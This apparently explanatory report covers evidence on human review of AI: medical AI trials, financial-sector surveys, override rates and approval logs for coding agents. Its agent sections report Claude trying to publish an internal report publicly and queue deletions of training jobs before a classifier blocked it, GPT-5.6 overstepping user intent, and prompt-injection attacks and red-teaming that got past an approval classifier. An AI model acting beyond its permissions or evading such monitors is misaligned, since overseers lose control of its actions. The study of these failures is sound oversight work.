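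Few medical AI products are tested in trials that measure their effect on patients. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. The trials below are therefore unusual, and their results may not be typical of medical AI.

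### MASAI: using a risk score to direct radiologists' attention

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each scan. Radiologists trained to read these scans are scarce. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which scans needed two radiologists.

The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, but it never cleared a scan by itself.

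Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard reading. The final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026). The counts of recalls and cancers found come from HealthDay's *AI Contributes to Early Detection of Clinically Relevant Breast Cancer* (2025).

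| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading with the AI and found 76 more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, so the number of false positives rose by only seven.

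Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They matter here because they include cancers that a second radiologist might have caught. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI must not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met this criterion because the upper limit was 18%.

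This trial is strong evidence for using an AI's risk score to direct human attention, because it assigned women to the arrangements at random and its two-year follow-up revealed many of the cancers that screening missed. Sorting scans by risk may also have reduced the low-prevalence effect, if radiologists searched harder among scans that the AI scored as high-risk. The trial cannot confirm this, because it introduced the score and the marks on the images together, and either could explain the gain.

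It also did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

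MASAI used one reader instead of two for most scans, but did not test using none. It therefore does not directly support leaving the invented insurer's routine claims without a reviewer. The insurer has to justify that with its own figures for losses and error rates. It could still copy the trial's follow-up by investigating a random sample of low-scoring claims several months later.

Many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, calls introducing it "a rather low bar", since it mainly means connecting software to existing IT systems. That may be true where radiologists already read scans one after another on a screen, but in a Kenyan clinic, connecting the software took most of the effort.

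### Penda Health: a tool that did little until its owners changed it

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check clinicians' decisions for mistakes, the reverse of the usual arrangement in which a person checks the AI. The clinician still has to judge whether each warning is right.

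In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to get advice, and did so in about 60% of visits. Penda's staff audited 100 cases and rated none of the advice unsafe. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in Penda's 100 cases would have been about one in 3,000, so the two groups probably judged harm differently.

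Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes. Clinicians kept out the other 48, a catch rate of about 42%. They also left the notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, although the tool's guidance nearly always agreed with local guidelines.

Penda then rebuilt the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the changes in order, the first five of which came before the launch on 30 January 2025.

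1. The tool began to check every visit automatically.
2. Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the next steps and felt awkward taking them back. Penda moved the check to the moment a clinician finished a section of the notes.
3. Acknowledging one warning could trigger a check of notes that the clinician was still writing, which led to a series of pointless pop-ups. Engineers removed that trigger.
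4. Too many red warnings concerned gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the tool more lenient about these. Missing vital signs still produced a red warning.
5. The tool originally showed only red pop-ups. Penda added a yellow bell for moderate concerns, which clinicians could ignore, and a green tick, because clinicians had been waiting in case a warning was on its way.
6. In February, clinicians' feedback led Penda to stop the tool from asking for tests that its clinics did not offer.
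7. Staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and discovered that heavy use had slowed the tool down, so its advice came too late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.
8. From 1 March, managers and respected colleagues coached clinicians and asked them to write their notes during the visit. Penda also told each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they compared with their peers.

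Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning but did not have to act on it, so Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. It also ran the tool silently for clinicians without access, to measure the same share for them. At launch the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the tool was having very little effect. After the repairs and coaching, it fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

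Without the silent comparison, which revealed the early failure, Penda would have known only that more than a third of visits ended in red. That could have meant that the patients were difficult or the warnings poor. The faster software and the coaching came close together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Some clinicians also ignored many warnings and got worse again towards the end, which the average does not show.

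### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study ran until 18 April 2025 and covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. In February, the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4% and both could have been due to chance, so an organisation that judged the tool on that month alone might have dropped it.

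There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with kappa scores between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

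In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate AI support at two Nigerian clinics, a design that depends less on notes.

The tool's colours were informative but far from reliable. The panel found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red and 34% of those where it was green, so clinicians could not rely on a green tick as approval. The extra checking also lengthened the median visit, from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 minutes with it.

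Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. Penda also had follow-up data for fewer than 40% of patients.

Two patients died in cases that Penda's safety team reviewed. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool, although the silent version had raised several red warnings that nobody saw. The other was an infant who came in February, when red warnings did not reliably appear on clinicians' screens. Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable. An organisation that plans a silent trial of high-stakes decisions should therefore decide in advance whether someone will look at the most urgent warnings, even if this weakens the comparison.

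### No clear benefit for patients

A second randomised trial of the tool started four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers and followed the patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm from a missed diagnosis.

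Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may help a little or not at all. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians could ignore.

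The notes did improve again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, expert physicians were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

The experts also looked at 1,000 red warnings. They rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in 28% of cases.

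Clinicians in this trial had no added incentives to use the tool, whereas in March Penda had coached its clinicians and compared them with one another. This may be one reason the tool achieved less, although the two studies also measured different things. If the benefit depends on coaching, an organisation has to budget for coaching permanently, not just for the launch.

An insurer that ran a similar trial would need to measure an outcome that matters to customers, such as the share of refusals that an independent reviewer would reverse, and not just whether files are better written. If it randomly assigned only eight reviewers, four to each group, one unusually good reviewer could determine the result. It could instead assign claims at random, so that every reviewer handles some with AI and some without, but reviewers may then apply what they learn from the AI to the other claims, which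 would make the AI look less useful than it is.

### Whether reviewers lose their own skills

Bainbridge's concern was that people lose practice as machines do more. The most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it.

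In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied what happened when 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, who had begun using such a system, worked without it. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

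The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed. For example, if doctors used the AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result an early signal and adds that three months cannot show whether a loss of skill lasts. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution.

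However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the past work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, but AI could help beginners learn and still make experts less attentive.

Penda's clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. This suggests clinicians had begun to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Penda did not take the tool away, so nobody knows whether they would have kept avoiding those mistakes without it.

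An organisation can check for loss of skill by having reviewers decide some cases without AI before the launch and again every few months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 84%, the insurer would need about 490 claims each time, or around 60 per reviewer. It should also test some reviewers who do not use the AI yet. If their accuracy falls too, the cause is more likely to be harder claims or a busy season than loss of skill.

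### Rare harms, new versions and other places

Investigators in the second Penda trial attributed no serious harm to the tool among 4,693 patients. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such harm is about one in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the tool could still cause some 250 serious harms annually even though the trial detected none. The researchers estimated that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Only monitoring during wider use can cover that many patients, and it usually lacks a randomised comparison group.

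Monitoring is also the stage with the least evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many proposals for how organisations should oversee AI after launch, but few studies of how they actually monitor, adapt and retire it. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* suggests tracking changes in equipment and patients, results for different groups, failures and new model versions.

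New versions are a particular problem because trials take so long. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its interval cancer results in 2026, when there was already a newer version of the AI it had tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two versions on past scans. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, so two radiologists would read more of these cancers under MASAI's rule. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

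A comparison on past scans cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, but it is far quicker than another trial. An organisation can follow it with a short silent run before installing an update, much as a change control plan would require. The Penda trial also tested a model, GPT-4o, that much stronger ones have since replaced. A stronger model may give better advice, but clinicians followed only a fifth of the old warnings in full and might ignore the new ones as well.

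Results may not carry over to other places either. MASAI took place in one national programme that already used two readers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two studies elsewhere in which radiologists found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI. These results are encouraging, but neither study was randomised. Penda is a private network of urban clinics with good electronic records and regular audits. A clinic with weaker care might gain more from the tool because its staff make more mistakes, or less because nobody there would have noticed that the warnings were arriving too late.

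## What surveys report and operating records show

Few organisations run trials like Penda's. Most evidence about human review at work comes from surveys, in which organisations describe their own practice, and from logs of what reviewers did. Surveys cover many organisations and can show which rules they have set. Logs show whether reviewers follow those rules, but seldom show whether their decisions were right.

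### What financial firms say about their agents

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October, reports the fourth official survey of AI in British finance. The Bank ran the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms answered, but only 105 completed the full version with the detailed questions on agents.

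Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents. Most used them to support people's decisions, but 46% had agents that acted within preset rules and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

The 22% of firms with agents that ask for approval is the survey's closest measure of oversight checkpoints. Since 46% of firms have rule-bound agents, at least 24% have rule-bound agents but none that ask for approval. That may be sensible if the rules allow only harmless actions, such as filing a document. No more than 9% of firms had or planned agents for work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

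The regulators say the results describe the participating firms, not the whole industry. DIGIT does not report how many firms the regulators approached, so the response rate is unclear. A firm that has lost track of its AI also has little reason to fill in a long questionnaire from its regulator. Even among the firms that responded, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards.

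Other surveys give very different figures, mostly because they count different things. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 93% of financial firms with agents gave them autonomy. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, ran a worldwide survey from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Digital Today. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the firms counted in its result as "already experimenting with agentic AI", though people often cite the result as the share of firms using agents. Experimenting could include a firm where two employees had tried an agent for an afternoon. FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases* reports a sample of 628 respondents in 151 countries, or about four per country.

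| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 105 UK firms | Firms with broadly autonomous agents | 2% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | Financial firms | Firms that give agents autonomy | 93% of the 62% with agents |
| Cambridge, 2026 | 628 respondents in 151 countries | Firms experimenting with agents | 52% |

The Cloud Security Alliance's figures mean that about 58% of all the firms it surveyed gave agents autonomy, compared with 2% in the British survey. Much of that gap disappears if "autonomy" includes acting within preset rules, as agents do at 46% of the British firms.

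In the regulators' previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 2% of AI uses made fully autonomous decisions. The 2026 figure matches, but it is a share of firms, so the two figures do not show that autonomy has stayed the same. An organisation that surveys its own departments should count uses and ask which actions in each one need a person's approval.

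### What hospitals and federal agencies report

Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2025 that about 65% of 2,425 US hospitals that answered the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had tested for bias. A hospital would have found the Epic Sepsis Model's faults by testing it locally, so more than a third of the hospitals using predictive models could have missed a similar failure. The survey does not show how good the tests were, or whether anyone stopped using a model that failed.

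The public inventories of US federal agencies are less open to interpretation. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 AI uses, 227 of which the agencies classed as affecting people's rights or safety. For most of the 227, the agencies had obtained extra time to put in place the safeguards required under the rules before M-25-21. Because an inventory names each system, outsiders can ask an agency about a particular missing safeguard, which they cannot do with an anonymous survey. However, staff may still ignore a safeguard that the inventory lists.

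### How often people overrule the system

Records from public agencies mostly show very few overrides. Advisers at Poland's employment offices changed the category the algorithm had assigned in fewer than one case in 100, according to figures published by the digital rights group Panoptykon. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported that staff disagreed with the tool in 3.2% of cases.

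These two figures may have different causes. Workload and pressure from managers may explain the Polish one. Catalan staff, however, answer many of the questions RisCanvi uses to calculate its score, so they can influence the result before they see it. If a staff member already thinks a prisoner is dangerous, their answers may reflect that, leaving them no reason to override the score.

Doctors often overrule software, and that is equally hard to interpret. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 prescription warnings at US outpatient clinics, covering problems such as allergies and duplicate drugs. Doctors overrode about 53% of them, and the researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate, so doctors were ignoring many useful warnings along with the useless ones. Most such warnings come from fixed rules, but Penda's clinicians also ignored many sound warnings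 from an AI.

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had already picked out claims where the test or treatment did not match a listed diagnosis, and the doctors could sign the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine care. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures are no evidence that they checked the individual claims.

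### How people answer an agent's requests

Companies that make coding agents can log each approval and refusal, so they have some of the most detailed records of human review. They also sell the agents, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures to explain why their products would prompt users for approval less often.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. This may be because people pay more attention to a single large decision than to a long series of small ones. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas most commands are harmless and give them no reason to refuse.

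To find out whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. A classifier, an AI model that sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

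The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had let through. Using both the testers and the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person paying this level of attention adds almost nothing as a second check.

People in Yan's experiment did far better, blocking 60% of unrequested actions, but more than a third of the actions they judged were unrequested. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is closer to daily work. They refused it about 17% of the time if they met it early, and about 5% of the time if they had already answered 50 or more requests. This drop is approval fatigue, and the low-prevalence effect may add to it.

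The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk, so real users may catch more. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked in this experiment, so an organisation cannot weigh the classifier's benefit against the work it would hold up.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for permission. Some of these rules allow any command, and many others allow any code in a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. An organisation that counts only refused requests would miss all the actions that ran without a request.

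### Whether scrutiny fades with experience

An earlier Anthropic study, published in February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. That could be an improvement if they step in when something looks wrong, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and many interruptions were for convenience, such as when Claude was slow. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's caveat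 that the product required approval by default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting they wanted. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Following the same people over time avoids that last problem. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) written by AI agents. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025. People approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. By then, they also asked for corrections half as often and wrote 22% fewer comments on the code.

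The researchers checked several other explanations for the rise in approvals. The code changes did not get shorter, and approval rose more with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date. Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everybody. In January 2025 the agents' code was less likely than people's to be approved, and by June it was about ten percentage points more likely.

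Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became less careful as their workload grew. But they did not measure the quality of the code, and the agents received updates during those months. Reviewers may have commented less because the code had improved. If the project owners had recorded which approved changes later caused a fault, the researchers could have compared early and late approvals. A rising fault rate would suggest carelessness, while a steady or falling one would suggest that the reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more.

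### Whether agents ask when they should

People can refuse a dangerous action only if the agent asks first. The *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for Operator, a web-browsing agent OpenAI released in January 2025. In OpenAI's tests, Operator asked before about 92% of the actions that called for it. If an agent asked that often and people refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop only about one dangerous action in eight.

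Claude Code also pauses on its own, more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. In the February study, 11% of these pauses were to get approval before acting, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. The higher rate on hard tasks suggests that the agent responds to difficulty, but it does not show how many risky actions the agent took without pausing. To calculate that, someone has to decide independently which actions should have prompted a request for approval.

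Individual cases show that a capable agent may act without asking, even when the stakes are high. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload an internal report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another session, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic's classifier blocked both attempts. Anthropic chose these cases to show that the classifier works, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attempts are.

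Newer models are not necessarily better at staying within limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, although it rarely did so. Retesting after a model change should therefore check whether the agent still asks when it should.

### Asking less often, about riskier actions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded to approval fatigue by having another AI decide most approval requests. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without reaching anything else. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a second agent judges the request, taking into account what the user asked for and how much damage the action could do.

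*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automatic review with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

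In tests with invented cases, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of actions in which Codex was overeager, such as deleting something irreversibly or weakening security. In three serious categories, it also refused 99.3% of actions that came from an attacker's hidden instructions. OpenAI warns that testers still misled it. The reviewing agent doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, and an agent that hid its purpose could make a harmful request look harmless.

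Auto mode, a similar system from Anthropic, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the company's individual and team plans in August 2026. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval doesn't work but objects that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, it had developed the attacks against an older model. Attackers who can practise on the current system may do better, as the safety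 company Apollo Research did when it looked for weaknesses in the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, 7% of Apollo's attacks still got through.

Whether an 11% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. If an organisation's agents attempted 100 dangerous commands a year, the classifier would let through 11, and people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would let through about 86. For commands that could destroy a customer database, 11 is still far too many. The organisation should block these commands outright or remove the agent's access to the database, because neither a tired person nor a classifier is reliable enough.

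Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, it found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer work or better habits.

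Asking users for approval less often might make them more careful with the remaining requests, since a larger share would be for risky actions. Neither company reports how often users refuse these requests, or how many of the refusals are right. An organisation that adopts such a system should record both, and test the remaining requests with seeded cases, as it would any other checkpoint.

An organisation should also check its settings after each update. Anthropic at first left auto mode optional for large organisations, but planned to email their administrators and then make it the default for them too. Administrators can set another default or turn auto mode off. If they overlook the email, most commands could start running without human approval, even at a company whose policy requires a person to approve every command.

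### What an override rate can mean

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve without reading. OpenAI's reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it judges, and OpenAI presents this as a sign that the agent seldom gets in the way. The two groups of requests differ, but the comparison shows that it is hard to judge a reviewer by its approval rate alone, since even an excellent reviewer may approve nearly everything if nearly everything is safe.

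The same is true of the 2% override rate in the insurance example, where one reviewer corrected every error and another corrected none. Three kinds of additional data can help tell the two reviewers apart.

| Added data | If reviewers caught every error | If they caught none | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Few accepted decisions turn out wrong | All the AI's errors reach customers | Many people never appeal, and some outcomes stay unknown |
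| Blind second review | The second person agrees with the overrides and the approvals | The second person disagrees with the overrides and finds errors among the approvals | Both people may make the same mistake |
| Review time | Long enough to read the case | Often too short to read it | A slow reviewer may be busy with something else |

Later outcomes, such as whether a code change caused a fault, are the most convincing evidence where they exist, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. In other work, the decision can make the outcome impossible to observe. If a prison keeps a man inside because of his RisCanvi score, nobody can learn whether he would have reoffended if released.

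An agency can run a blind second review before outcomes are known. Suppose officers at the invented benefits agency review 10,000 recommendations and overturn 200, an override rate of 2%. The agency selects the files for 100 of the overturned recommendations and 490 of the 9,800 accepted ones, removes the tool's recommendation and the officer's decision from each, and gives them to experienced staff. The staff agree with 60 of the 100 overrides and find four errors among the 490 accepted recommendations.

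In the scaled-up figures, the officers corrected about 120 of the tool's errors and missed about 80. The tool's error rate is therefore 2%, the same as the override rate, but the officers' catch rate is only 60%. They also changed about 80 correct recommendations to wrong ones, a wrong-override rate of 0.8%.

The estimate is rough because it depends on four missed errors. Even if the figure of 120 were exact, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from about 37% to 79%. Narrowing it to between 52% and 67% would take ten times as many accepted recommendations, or 4,900 files. Measuring the catch rate with seeded cases takes less work, but a blind review finds the errors the tool actually makes, including kinds nobody thought to plant. An agency could start with a blind review of a few hundred files and use the errors it finds to write better seeded cases.

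Checking only the overrides, which are easy to find in the log, could mislead the agency. It would learn that 60% of them were right, but it would not find the errors that officers missed. It also has to sample the accepted recommendations, even though nearly all of them will be correct.

Review time is the easiest of the three to measure, and it is most useful when it is too short for a real review, as at Cigna. Longer times are harder to interpret. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while people wrote fewer comments. Most of the increase was probably time spent waiting in a queue. An organisation should therefore measure how long the case is open on the reviewer's screen, and whether the reviewer opens the documents needed to judge it.

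### Where stated practice and recorded behaviour part

Coding agents are among the most common kinds of agent in British finance, according to DIGIT. A bank could truthfully tell the Bank of England that its coding agent needs approval for certain actions, even if many of its programmers had set the agent to proceed without it. Anthropic's figures cover users of all kinds, and a bank can lock such settings centrally, so the problem may be smaller at banks. But the manager who fills in the survey will not know whether programmers have turned approval off unless somebody has checked the settings.

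Surveys and logs also measure oversight differently. Claude Code's most experienced users are less likely than beginners to approve each action, but they interrupt the agent more often. A survey that counted only approvals would make them look less involved, although a beginner who clicks "yes" 50 times may be paying less attention.

The logs also have large gaps. The most detailed logs come from software development, which accounted for nearly half of all agent activity through Anthropic's programming interface in the February study. Programmers can read commands and often undo mistakes, so they may behave differently from a benefits officer or a nurse. No comparable public records exist for agents that make payments or write to customers, partly because few firms use agents for this work yet.

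Regulators could narrow the gap by asking for a few numbers from the logs alongside the usual questions about policy. A firm that says it requires approval could report how many actions its agents took last month, how many went to a person for approval and how many that person refused. It could also have someone reassess a sample of the approved actions and report how many should have been refused. A firm that can't produce these numbers will learn that its logs are inadequate.

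## What inquiries and stopped projects reveal

A log can record that an officer approved a debt, but not that another department had already received advice that the debt was unlawful. Inquiries can obtain such advice and question the people who received it, as Australia's royal commission on Robodebt did before reporting in July 2023.

### Robodebt: a pilot that could not answer the legal question

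Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records used for Robodebt covered longer periods, so the system spread the income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits, but the average makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 every fortnight, so the system calculates a debt.

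Before Robodebt, officers treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for instance by asking the employer for payslips, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. The new system shifted that work to recipients. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips from as far back as 2010, the system used the average. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* sums up the commission's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Removing the officers' investigations did great harm, but adding an officer only to confirm each debt would have helped little, because the officer would have applied the same averaging rule. The scheme also needed a legal check before it started.

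Officials had several chances to make one. According to LSJ, an Australian legal journal, the Department of Human Services set out the idea in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. In November, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. In January 2015 the responsible minister was briefed that the law might need to change.

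The scheme nevertheless began as a pilot that year, and the government expanded it in later budgets, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A pilot can show how many people reply and how much money comes in, but not whether the debts are lawful. It may even hide unlawful debts, because every person who pays a debt they do not owe looks like a success.

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's bank regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several oversight agencies had held inquiries by then and that a tribunal had repeatedly ruled against averaging. The tribunal did not publish these first-level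 rulings, and the department did not appeal the ones it lost, so each ruling helped one person without changing the scheme. An insurer makes the same mistake if it pays every customer who wins an appeal but never looks for a common cause.

The Australian Government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). It agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. It has since accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. In one, the commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, including a clear way for people to seek review and rules that outside experts can examine.

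### The Dutch benefits affair: reviewers who saw only a score

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they were incorrect, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. But the system gave them no reason for a high score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials therefore could not judge whether the score was justified.

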